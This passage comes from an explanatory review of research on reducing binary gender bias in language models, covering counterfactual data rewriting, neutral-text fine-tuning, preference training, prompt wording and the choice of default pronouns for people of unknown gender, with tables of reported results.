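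When Webster and colleagues trained existing models further on only the swapped sentences, the models sometimes over-corrected and linked occupations to the opposite gender. Training from scratch on both the original and swapped sentences worked better. In a large version of BERT trained this way, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and the model's tendency to link "she" to it fell from 0.37 to 0.25. On a test of whether the model scored "a nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", a similar correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

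Other measures did not improve. On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, the model's accuracy gap was still linked about as strongly to women's share of an occupation. Associations with first names barely weakened, because the word list contained no names. In another experiment, Webster and colleagues swapped names beginning with A to M for names of randomly chosen gender. This also somewhat weakened the associations of names beginning with N to Z, which they had not replaced, so the method can affect words outside its list. All the tests covered only men and women.

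### Rewriting a pretraining corpus

Simple replacement rules make grammatical mistakes, so Qian, Ross and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting instead (*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, 2022). They hired 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages by changing the gender, race or age of someone in each one, and 70 percent of the rewrites concerned gender. They then fine-tuned a language model on the resulting 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages.

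Qian and colleagues used this model to rewrite RoBERTa's training corpus. In each stretch of 256 tokens, the software picked one demographic word and a new group at random, and the model changed that word and any others that depended on it. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the corpus stayed the same size. They then trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten corpus. The table compares FairBERTa with RoBERTa at two corpus sizes.

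| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons showing gender bias (HolisticBias) | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| Association tests showing bias (WEAT and SEAT) | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Preference for gender stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Preference for age stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |

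CrowS-Pairs compares a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, and its ideal score is 50 percent. For the other measures, lower is better. The gender scores improved at both sizes, but the results for age and race were mixed. The comparison on the smaller corpus is fairer because the researchers trained both models themselves, whereas the larger RoBERTa was the published version. Average scores on a set of general language tests differed by less than half a point at either size.

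The rewriting model had three gender labels: man, woman and "non-binary/underspecified". If the only demographic word in a passage was "lady", the model was equally likely to change the person to a man or to "non-binary/underspecified". The new corpus therefore probably contained much more singular "they" than the original.

The third label covers both non-binary people and people whose gender the text doesn't give. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the difference but combined the two groups because English often makes them impossible to tell apart. In "every teacher loves their students", the teachers might be non-binary, or the writer might not know or care about their gender. In one rewritten passage, someone "spun to their feet" and felt a dagger against "their throat", and only the singular "throat" shows that this is one person.

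The researchers left an analysis of the third label and of neopronouns in the data to future work. They also report a single score for gender, which doesn't show how FairBERTa treats non-binary people.

The procedure did create some variety that ordinary corpora lack. Crowdworkers changed words for a person's gender but not words for body parts, so a few passages describe people whose bodies don't fit the usual assumptions about their gender. Qian and colleagues kept these passages to include transgender people.

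### Fine-tuning on gender-neutral text

Training FairBERTa took 256 graphics processors. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) fine-tuned three models in a total of 30 hours on one processor.

They first searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with gendered beginnings or endings, such as "man-" and "-girl". "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "congressman" outnumbered "congresswoman" by 4,551 to 419. After checking the words against a dictionary and removing false matches such as surnames, they chose one neutral replacement for each. "Crewman" became "crew member", "hitman" became "assassin" and "man-crush" became "crush". The resulting catalogue has 692 pairs, including plurals, compared with the 91 used by an earlier rewriting tool.

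Bartl and Leavy then took news, Wikipedia and other web text, replaced the gendered nouns using both lists, and kept only the lines that had changed. The resulting dataset, the Tiny Heap, has 514,000 tokens. In a second version, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they", so "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters".

They fine-tuned GPT-2, PHI-1.5 and RoBERTa-large, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters, for one or three passes through each version. They used three measures:

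- CrowS-Pairs, with an ideal score of 50 percent.
- RedditBias, which compares how surprising a model finds sentences such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning" and the same sentence with "dad". Bartl and Leavy interpret negative scores as stereotyping.
- HONEST, the percentage of hurtful words a model uses to complete sentences about people. Lower is better.

RedditBias and HONEST each have one score for men and women and another for LGBTQ+ people. The table gives all the results.

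| Model | Passes | Words changed | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias, men and women | RedditBias, LGBTQ+ | HONEST, men and women | HONEST, LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | None | 56.9 | −1.28 | −1.65 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| | 1 | Nouns | 55.0 | −2.01 | −0.39 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| | 1 | Nouns and pronouns | 55.0 | −0.77 | −0.69 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| | 3 | Nouns | 54.6 | −1.54 | −0.81 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
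| | 3 | Nouns and pronouns | 54.2 | −1.54 | −1.09 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| PHI-1.5 | 0 | None | 55.7 | −1.83 | −0.34 | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| | 1 | Nouns | 51.2 | −2.06 | −2.32 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| | 1 | Nouns and pronouns | 50.8 | −2.26 | −2.42 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| | 3 | Nouns | 51.9 | −2.72 | −2.87 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| | 3 | Nouns and pronouns | 51.9 | −2.71 | −2.16 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | None | 60.2 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
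| | 1 | Nouns | 50.2 | −0.56 | 1.42 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| | 1 | Nouns and pronouns | 56.3 | −2.62 | −0.06 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| | 3 | Nouns | 52.9 | −1.61 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| | 3 | Nouns and pronouns | 49.0 | 0.22 | 2.18 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Bartl and Leavy report an overall reduction in stereotyping, but the result depends heavily on the measure. All 12 fine-tuned versions improved on CrowS-Pairs. On the RedditBias score for men and women, two versions improved and ten worsened. On HONEST, six versions improved for men and women, and nine improved for LGBTQ+ people.

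PHI-1.5, the newest of the three models, did worst. Its RedditBias scores and its HONEST score for men and women worsened in every version. Many of the RedditBias changes in the other models could be noise, since none of the scores before fine-tuning was statistically significant. But seven of the eight RedditBias scores for the fine-tuned PHI-1.5 were statistically significant.

RoBERTa's RedditBias score of 2.18 for LGBTQ+ people is a significant difference in the opposite direction, although Bartl and Leavy treat it as the model's best score. Another version scored −0.06, which is much closer to no preference. Changing pronouns as well as nouns did not consistently improve any of the measures.

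None of these measures shows which pronoun a model uses when a person's gender is unspecified. A later study, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025), came closer by testing how the fine-tuned GPT-2 models referred again to someone introduced with a gender-neutral noun. Masculine words were still the most probable, although the fine-tuning should have favoured neutral ones, possibly because half a million tokens are too few to change a default learned from billions. The study suggests that fine-tuning may still help models accept singular "they".

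In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy used the same kind of rewriting but trained word embeddings from scratch on 250 million neutralized tokens, with no original text. A score for the strength of links between gendered words and stereotypical jobs fell from 0.97 to 0.76. But a classifier could still separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent before. The new embeddings also had no entries for "he" or "she". The researchers suggest that future work could rewrite only some of the pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general.

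Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, used much less text. They found the passages in which BERT's predictions differed most between male and female words, changed the gendered words and fine-tuned BERT on as few as 10 passages. In one version, they replaced the gendered words with neutral ones such as "they" and "schoolkid", and in another with phrases that name both genders, such as "he or she". The table shows the main results. StereoSet, like CrowS-Pairs, has an ideal stereotype score of 50. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model rated a meaningful word as more likely than a meaningless one.

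| Replacement | Passages | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2 |
| "He or she" | 10 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
| "He or she" | 100 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7 |
| Neutral words | 10 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| Neutral words | 100 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6 |

Ten passages were enough to lower one stereotype score by almost three points. But the more effective replacement, "he or she", is itself binary and also reduced BERT's language ability more. Neutral words did not improve the StereoSet score. Thakur and colleagues considered only men and women and did not test whether BERT became more likely to use "they" for one person. Their results are therefore not evidence that a handful of sentences could correct binary gender bias.

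### Writing by and about LGBTQ+ people

Text by and about LGBTQ+ people could supply the examples of non-binary lives that neutralized text lacks. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on such text reduces stereotypes. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group, and the other applies it to a straight or cisgender one. A model scores 50 if it assigns the higher probability to the LGBTQ+ sentence in half of the pairs.

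Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned 16 models on about 119,000 American news articles on LGBTQ+ issues and, separately, on 4.3 million tweets. The two collections had almost the same number of sentences. The average score was 66.5 before fine-tuning, 57.2 after training on news and 49.5 after training on tweets. They conclude that a community's own writing works better than journalism about it. But they found the tweets by searching for anti-trans bill numbers and related hashtags, which doesn't show who wrote them. Tweets found this way are also often about legislation and probably less often about non-binary people's jobs or families.

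Although the average score was 49.5, individual models were about 7.5 points from 50 on average, half of them above it and half below. One version of GPT-2 fell to 36.7, which means it had become more likely to apply the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what a score below 50 means in practice. On the news articles, one model's score rose from 65.1 to 73.9.

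The training was much less effective against stereotypes about non-binary people than against stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general. News also worked better than tweets for non-binary people, although tweets worked better overall. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the text by group and balancing it. Their test measures hostile stereotypes, so a model could get a perfect score and still assume that everyone named Alex is a man or a woman.

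The Non-Binary Wiki, an online reference work, is a more obvious source of examples of pronouns in use. Dev and colleagues used it to find sentences with singular "they", but they warn that it consists mostly of short biographies, has less varied sentences than Wikipedia and is dominated by Western cultures. Fine-tuning on it might teach a model to summarize a non-binary musician's career but give it few examples of the pronouns in dialogue or medical records.

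### Preventing the loss of other abilities

Further training on a small, specialized set of text can make a model worse at everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Fatemi and colleagues measured it in RoBERTa and proposed a remedy called GEEP (Gender Equality Prompt).

GEEP's training text consists of Wikipedia sentences that mention occupations, plus copies with male and female words swapped, for a total of 6.1 gigabytes. GEEP freezes all of RoBERTa's parameters, which the usual method would adjust on this text, and gives each of 303 occupations a new embedding with random starting values. Training changes only these embeddings, and the model uses them whenever an occupation such as "nurse" appears. With 768 numbers per embedding, GEEP adds $303 \times 768 = 232{,}704$ parameters, or about 0.2 percent of the model's size.

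The table shows how well each model linked pronouns to the right person and performed on general language tests. The researchers also repeated the extra training on the same Wikipedia text without swapping any words, which separates the effect of the training from the effect of the swaps.

| Training | Pronoun accuracy | General average | Judging grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 50.9 | 86.5 | 64.1 |
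| All parameters, swapped text | 57.3 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| All parameters, unswapped text | not reported | 81.4 | 40.2 |
| GEEP, swapped text | 64.5 | 83.3 | 50.5 |
| GEEP, unswapped text | not reported | 85.1 | 59.6 |

Retraining all the parameters lowered the general average by 6.3 points. Retraining on unswapped text lowered it by 5.1 points, so most of the loss came from the narrow extra training, not from the changes to gendered words. GEEP roughly halved the loss and improved pronoun accuracy more than full retraining did. It didn't prevent forgetting completely, because replacing the embedding for "nurse" discards all the information in the old one, including information unrelated to gender.

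GEEP's training text contained only "he" and "she" versions, so it offers no evidence about "they". The method could use other pronouns, and training only embeddings also worked well in the experiments that kept each neopronoun as a single token. But GEEP acts only on listed occupations, so it wouldn't affect a message about Leslie that doesn't mention a job.

Improving the added text can also limit the damage to a model's language ability. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped male and female words, then used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rephrase each sentence with more context. They dropped the 30 percent of sentences for which a smaller model had the highest uncertainty about meaning, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest. Plain swapping lowered BERT's language score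 from 79.9 to 68.4, while training on the rephrased sentences lowered it only to 78.7. The rephrased sentences also reduced the StereoSet score from 60.0 to 57.8, a slightly larger drop than with plain swapping. However, they also reproduce patterns from the larger model, which may itself default to binary gender.

In experiments by Webster and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues, models trained on altered text from the start lost little or no general ability. This supports Fatemi and colleagues' finding that narrow extra training causes most of the loss. Developers who plan to train a new model anyway could therefore add altered text at much lower risk, as long as it is a modest part of a varied corpus.

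### False sentences and a third category

Artificial text can be ungrammatical. Fatemi and colleagues found no grammatical errors in a sample of 500 sentences, but in a wider search they found cases where the software had changed a pronoun to "he" and left "spinster" unchanged, which was not on its word list. Bartl and Leavy replaced words without considering context and acknowledge that some results may be nonsense. Thakur and colleagues advise against applying their "he or she" phrases to a whole dataset.

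Artificial text can also be false. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, Queen Victoria becomes "King Victor", who takes an interest in Albert's education for his future role as "his husband". The researchers accept invented history as part of the method but warn against using the method for tasks that depend on facts, such as detecting misinformation. They also cite a study in which hate speech detectors trained on altered text more often flagged harmless mentions of identity groups.

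Adding copies is safer than replacing the originals, because the true sentence about Queen Victoria stays in the corpus. Developers can reduce the risk further by changing only sentences about people in general, as Schaefer and Roberts did with "the surgeon". They can also take examples of particular non-binary people from real writing or from stories that are recognizably fictional.

A harder objection, from Dev and colleagues, is that treating non-binary genders as a single third group alongside men and women is counterproductive. People in their survey saw it as harmful. The group would include genderfluid people, whose gender may change over time, and agender people, who may have no gender. If every added sentence about a non-binary person uses "they", a model could learn that all non-binary people use "they" and then misgender one who uses "she". Dev and colleagues also doubt that language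 models should represent gender as fixed categories, and they want non-binary people to take part throughout the work, including labelling data.

Developers could write examples in which non-binary people use various pronouns, change pronouns or use none, and in which some people who use "they" are women or men. Deciding how many examples each group should get would be harder, and any list of groups would leave someone out.

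### Tests on larger models

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those behind current chatbots. Neither Bartl and Leavy nor Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Even in 2026, the newest model that Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned had about one billion parameters. They also worked mainly with two genders.

In a larger experiment, *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) fine-tunes seven open models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters each to proofread and translate text according to rules for gender-inclusive Polish. This teaches the models to follow explicit guidelines when someone asks for inclusive text, which is a different skill from leaving Alex's gender open in an ordinary English summary.

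Results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Even between PHI-1.5 and GPT-2, which are about the same size, the effects differed: the same fine-tuning text lowered GPT-2's rate of hurtful completions about men and women but raised PHI-1.5's. A large model might need fewer examples because it can already use "they" and "xe", or more because it learned its binary default from far more text. A useful test would be to fine-tune a current model on sentences with "he", "she", "they" and neopronouns, then check its summaries, stories and general abilities.

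## Preference training, instructions and neutral answers

Developers can also change how a chatbot writes about Alex without changing the pretraining corpus, either through the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot or through instructions added to the chatbot's input before each answer. Both methods build on what the model learned from its corpus, so the old default affects how well they work.

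### How preference training changes a default

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. Suppose one summary of the hospital newsletter calls Alex "she" and another, otherwise identical, calls Alex "they". A rater picks one, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, also keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalizes the new model for drifting away from it. If $r(x, y)$ is a score for how much raters like answer $y$ to request $x$, the ideal result is

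$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Preference training therefore multiplies the old probabilities. Suppose raters slightly favour "they", choosing it over "he" or "she" about 56 percent of the time. In the standard model of such choices, "they" has a score advantage of about 0.23. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the probability of "they" by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

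| Pronoun | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she | 70% | 30% |
| he | 15% | 6% |
| they | 15% | 64% |

A slight preference among raters makes "they" the most likely pronoun, but "she" is still almost five times as likely as "he", so the stereotype remains. A similar preference for "xe" would only raise its probability from, say, one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000. Actual training usually stops well short of this ideal, and it can only instill a pronoun preference if some of the response pairs differ in their pronouns.

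### Bias against gender-diverse people after preference training

Training a model to be helpful and harmless does not reliably make it fairer to transgender and non-binary people. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested this on four pretrained models from the Pythia and Llama families. They compared each with three further versions: one fine-tuned on example answers, one trained with DPO, and one fine-tuned and then trained with DPO.

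The researchers had each model continue 90,000 prompts, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", five times each. A classifier then judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of negative judgments was for gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

| Model | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned | DPO | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
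|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models. The paper reports a significant decrease in three of the four models, but the gap in Llama 7B fell by only 0.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. In Llama 13B, the gap more than doubled. When DPO followed fine-tuning, as it usually does, every model except Pythia 2.8B ended with a wider gap than its pretrained version.

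Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data is the cause. Some of the preference data contains insults and other harmful material, included to show a model what to refuse. DPO uses both the better and the worse answer, so the model can learn the difference, while fine-tuning on the same data uses only the better answer, which may still repeat something stigmatizing. They did not test this explanation.

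Many of the continuations that became more negative were about hardship or rejection. In one prompt, someone named Gentle was living as "an out and proud bigender person". The pretrained Llama 13B went on to describe a slow but important transition. After DPO, it wrote that Gentle was "living a lie" and feared being fired. A wider gap means that the model more often turns a neutral fact about someone into a sad story, but it does not always mean more hostility, because such a story may describe prejudice without endorsing it.

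A second test used 15,600 pairs of derogatory sentences from WinoQueer, the set of stereotypes collected from LGBTQ+ people. One sentence in each pair was about a gender-diverse group and the other made the same claim about a binary one. The researchers checked which sentence DPO had made more probable relative to the reference model:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In seven of the eight DPO models, this favoured the sentence about the gender-diverse group significantly more than half the time, and in one Llama model it did so 91.5 percent of the time. Fine-tuning before DPO lowered the rate in three of the four models, although it had widened the gap in the first test. Because every sentence was derogatory, the test could not rule out that DPO had made words such as "transgender" more probable in any sentence, including a kind one.

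These models are now several generations old, and neither test measured which pronoun a model uses for someone whose gender is unknown. Ovalle and colleagues also found that developers' published bias tests for 15 leading chat models of the time regularly covered women and men but rarely anyone else.

### Changes between training stages in OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* follows a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through four stages: pretraining, fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check. At each stage, the researchers asked the model to write about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. Another model labelled the main character in each of the 9,600 texts as male, female or neither.

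The odds that a character was a woman rather than a man were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning as after pretraining, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If half the pretrained model's characters had been women, the share would have risen to 70, 73 and 76 percent after these stages. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest.

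Later training made female characters more common but left the stereotypes about jobs in place, much as multiplying the probability of "she" by the same number for every job would. Across all training stages, compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

The fine-tuning text does not explain the change. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common in it than male ones, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts. The pretrained model could only continue a text, so the researchers gave it the start of a first-person description, but they asked the later versions for a story. The three later versions had the same prompt, but the confidence intervals for their odds ratios overlap, so the steady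 rise between them is less certain.

The study measured only men and women. It left texts labelled "neither" out of the odds, so even if fine-tuning had doubled the number of stories that did not specify gender, the ratios would not show it.

### Asking for correct, natural or inclusive language

Instructions can change which pronouns a model uses without any training. Users can include instructions in a request, and developers can put them in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message. *Do language models practice what they preach?* tests how the wording of instructions affects whether nine models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, use singular "they" and neutral job titles.

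The researchers used sentences such as "Hayden left their computer on" with the pronoun missing, and measured how much of the probability went to the neutral form:

$$\text{neutral share} = \frac{P(\text{their})}{P(\text{their}) + P(\text{her}) + P(\text{his})}.$$

The researchers put different instructions before the sentence. They asked for "correct" or "natural" language, asked the model to sound "conservative" or "progressive", or described a view, such as wanting to avoid misgendering anyone or wanting to follow traditional values.

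For pronouns, the "correct" and "natural" instructions gave results closest to those from the conservative instructions. For job titles, the same was mostly true when the researchers used descriptions of political views, but the results were mixed when they used political labels. The researchers suggest that words like "congressperson" have become standard across the political spectrum, while singular "they" has not.

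They call this pattern a political bias, but it could have a less political cause. Suppose a model gives "their" a 5 percent share by default, 6 percent when asked to sound conservative and 40 percent when asked to sound progressive. If the model ignored the word "correct" in a request for correct English, the share would stay at 5 percent and count as close to conservative. Either way, a user who asks for correct English would usually get "he" or "she" and might conclude that "they" is an error.

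A second experiment compared more direct instructions. The table gives approximate shares for "they", calculated from the study's regression coefficients, assuming the study used the standard logistic form.

| Model | Training after pretraining | No instruction | "Gender inclusive" language | Hayden "uses they/them pronouns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 4% | 7% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | Fine-tuning | 3% | 56% | 85% |
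| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Fine-tuning and preference training | 5% | 75% | 90% |

All three models usually avoided "they" when given no instruction and usually used it when the prompt stated Hayden's pronouns. The models differed most when the prompt only asked for inclusive language. Those with further training followed that request far more often than Llama, but they also differed from it in size and pretraining data. This suggests that further training may affect how a model responds to instructions more than it affects the model's default pronoun choice.

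Most of the GPT and Llama models were more likely to use "they" when the prompt merely mentioned a choice of pronouns, or when it asked for the "best" word instead of the most likely one. Gao and Kreiss found a similar effect with prompts that looked like bias tests. A chatbot might therefore recommend inclusive language when asked about it but still write "she" for Alex in the next summary.

### Neutral words for some people and not others

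*Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions* (Watson, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how four chat models, including GPT-4o, revised sentences from personal web pages on behalf of a "friend". Each of the 527 sentences had three versions, with different forms of a job title or similar noun, such as "fireman", "firewoman" and "firefighter". Each prompt indicated the friend's gender or pronouns in one of nine ways, for a total of 14,229 prompts.

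All four models tended to replace gendered nouns with neutral ones. If the friend was non-binary or used "they", the models almost always chose a neutral noun when they changed a gendered one. They more often kept a noun that matched the friend's gender, or changed a mismatched noun to a matching one, when the friend was a woman or a man. They also revised more when the prompt stated the friend's pronouns than when it only used one, as in "her 'About Me' page".

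The models' explanations varied in the same way. When they replaced a gendered noun with a neutral one, 58 percent of the explanatory sentences for non-binary people contained words such as "inclusive", compared with 43 percent for women and men. Words such as "professional" appeared in 4 percent of the sentences for non-binary people and 19 percent of those for women and men. The models also gave reasons for opposite edits, removing "outdoorsman" in one case to be more inclusive and "outdoorsperson" in another to sound more natural.

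Whether this is a fault depends on the aim of the reform. Feminist reformers wanted "firefighter" for everyone, so that the job would have no gender. If only non-binary people are called firefighters and everyone else is called a fireman or firewoman, the neutral word becomes a label for a third group. Trans-inclusive reformers also favour neutral words when gender is unknown, but want people to be able to choose gendered ones. A trans woman may want to be called a "chairwoman", and changing that to "chair" can hide a gender she wants others to recognize. Watson and colleagues call this degendering. In their prompts, the friend was writing the page, so a model that replaced the noun may also have overridden the friend's choice.

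### Neutral animals and missing women

A model that tends to avoid assigning gender can still favor one when it does. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal says, "I must go to the river" (or to a farm, kitchen or store). The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt gave no gender. They ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperature settings, producing 23,800 stories. Temperature made little difference.

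They classified each story by the pronouns used for the animal. The neutral column below includes stories that used "it" or only repeated the animal's name. Just two stories used "they" for a single animal. The human figures come from 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who continued a nearly identical story set at the river. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Writer | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered stories |
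|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear.

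Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. That figure comes from comparing the models' stories in all four settings with a human survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8 percent of the animals were female and 31.6 percent were male. Comparing only the river stories is fairer, and it shows that the models made animals female about a fifth as often as people did, but also made them male less often.

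The researchers argue that neutrality can erase people, because it makes a model look fair while female characters almost disappear. They speculate that developers trained the models to be neutral to reduce bias, but they didn't observe that training. People also used "it", which is a normal English word for an animal.

The differences between models do not suggest that female animals are scarce because of neutral answers. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. If the models had given every neutral animal a gender in the same proportions as the others, about 5 percent of the animals would have been female and 95 percent male. Female animals would still have been much rarer than in the human stories.

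The evidence from cats fits the researchers' argument better. People made cats female more often than any other animal, but the models described cats neutrally in 88.6 percent of the river stories, compared with 52.7 percent for people. Training that mainly replaced "she" with "it" would have removed female characters but left most of the male ones. Running the same prompts on OLMo 3 before and after each stage of its training would test this, since those versions are all public.

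The results may also not apply to stories about people, because a chatbot can't call a person such as Alex "it". But they show that a count of neutral answers is a poor measure of fairness on its own. A model that wrote 98 neutral stories and two about men would score well on neutrality without writing about a woman or a non-binary person.

### Three possible defaults

When the text leaves Alex's gender open, a chatbot can use "they", avoid pronouns, or vary the gender from one answer to the next.

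| Default | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use "they" | Alex stayed because they were worried about their patients. | Does not assign a binary gender | Can sound plural, or suggest that Alex is non-binary |
| Avoid pronouns | Concern for patients kept Alex on the ward. | Does not guess and avoids a disputed usage | Becomes awkward in a long text |
| Vary gender | "She" in one answer, "he" or "they" in another | Shows readers a range of people | Each answer may be wrong about a real person |

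Varying characters' gender suits fiction because there is no real person to misgender. Finkley and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with a more equal mix of genders and some characters' gender left ambiguous. Developers would have to choose the mix, and a reader who asks for only one story would not see the variety.

For real people, variation is a poor default. Suppose 87 percent of nurses use "she", 11 percent "he" and 2 percent "they", and a chatbot draws pronouns at random in those proportions. It would pick the right one

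$$0.87^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. A chatbot that wrote "she" for every nurse would be right 87 percent of the time, but would misgender every nurse who uses only "he" or "they". Using "they" or no pronoun avoids the guess, and neither counted as an error when *ProText* scored rewritten messages.

Avoiding pronouns works well in a two-sentence summary. In a long biography, repeating "Alex" in every clause is tiring to read.

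Users disagree about neutral answers too. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about stories that ChatGPT had written in February 2024. When the prompt asked for a story about "a person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of 40 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. When the prompt said "a non-binary person", ChatGPT always used "they", and the plot was often about being misgendered or struggling for acceptance.

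Some non-binary and transgender participants liked that the "person" stories contained fewer assumptions about gender. Others thought these stories left out people like them, and three found the lack of diversity offensive. One said that ChatGPT "would never give a trans character unless explicitly asked for it". Women tended to find the stories generic. One man did not mind which gender the model used, but thought an unequal distribution of genders might be a sign of bias.

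These reactions provide little evidence about singular "they" as a default, since 37 of the 40 "person" stories used "he" or "she". The sample was also small, and the version of ChatGPT is long out of date. But the interviews show that a character without a stated gender can seem inclusive to one non-binary reader and evasive to another.

Several participants wanted the chatbot to ask a clarifying question or offer more than one answer. A question would make sense before the chatbot drafts a reference letter, because a wrong pronoun could embarrass the user. It would be irritating before a two-line summary, and no user is there to answer it when software summarizes thousands of newsletters overnight.

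### The dispute over the default

Supporters of a neutral default argue that a chatbot should not guess people's gender, because its mistakes hurt the same people every time. If it writes "she" for every nurse, most nurses never notice, but a nurse who uses only "they" is always misgendered. Supporters disagree about whether "they" is enough. Those who worry about degendering or about women being left out want a model to give some people a specific gender and leave others' unspecified.

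Others want a chatbot to write as most people do. A user who asks for a letter about a nurse named Jennifer probably expects "she", and may be confused by "they" or have to correct it. Common usage also supports some neutral wording. Even the *City Journal* writer who objects to pressure to use "they" for a specific individual accepts it for people in general. Alex falls between these cases because Alex is a specific person whose gender the writer does not know.

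Someone who favours ordinary usage could still object when a model guesses a person's gender. A journalist who calls a nurse "she" has usually met the nurse or checked, but a model that has learned how often "she" follows "nurse" can produce the word without any information about that nurse's gender. A careful writer who did not know would ask, or word the sentence to avoid specifying it.

A further objection is that developers should not build disputed ideas about gender into a tool that people of all opinions use. Someone who believes that everyone is either male or female may see a deliberate preference for "they" as an attempt to teach a different view. Supporters of "they" can reply that a default of "he" or "she" also reflects a view of gender. The objector can answer that a habit learned from millions of writers is different from one that a company adds on purpose.

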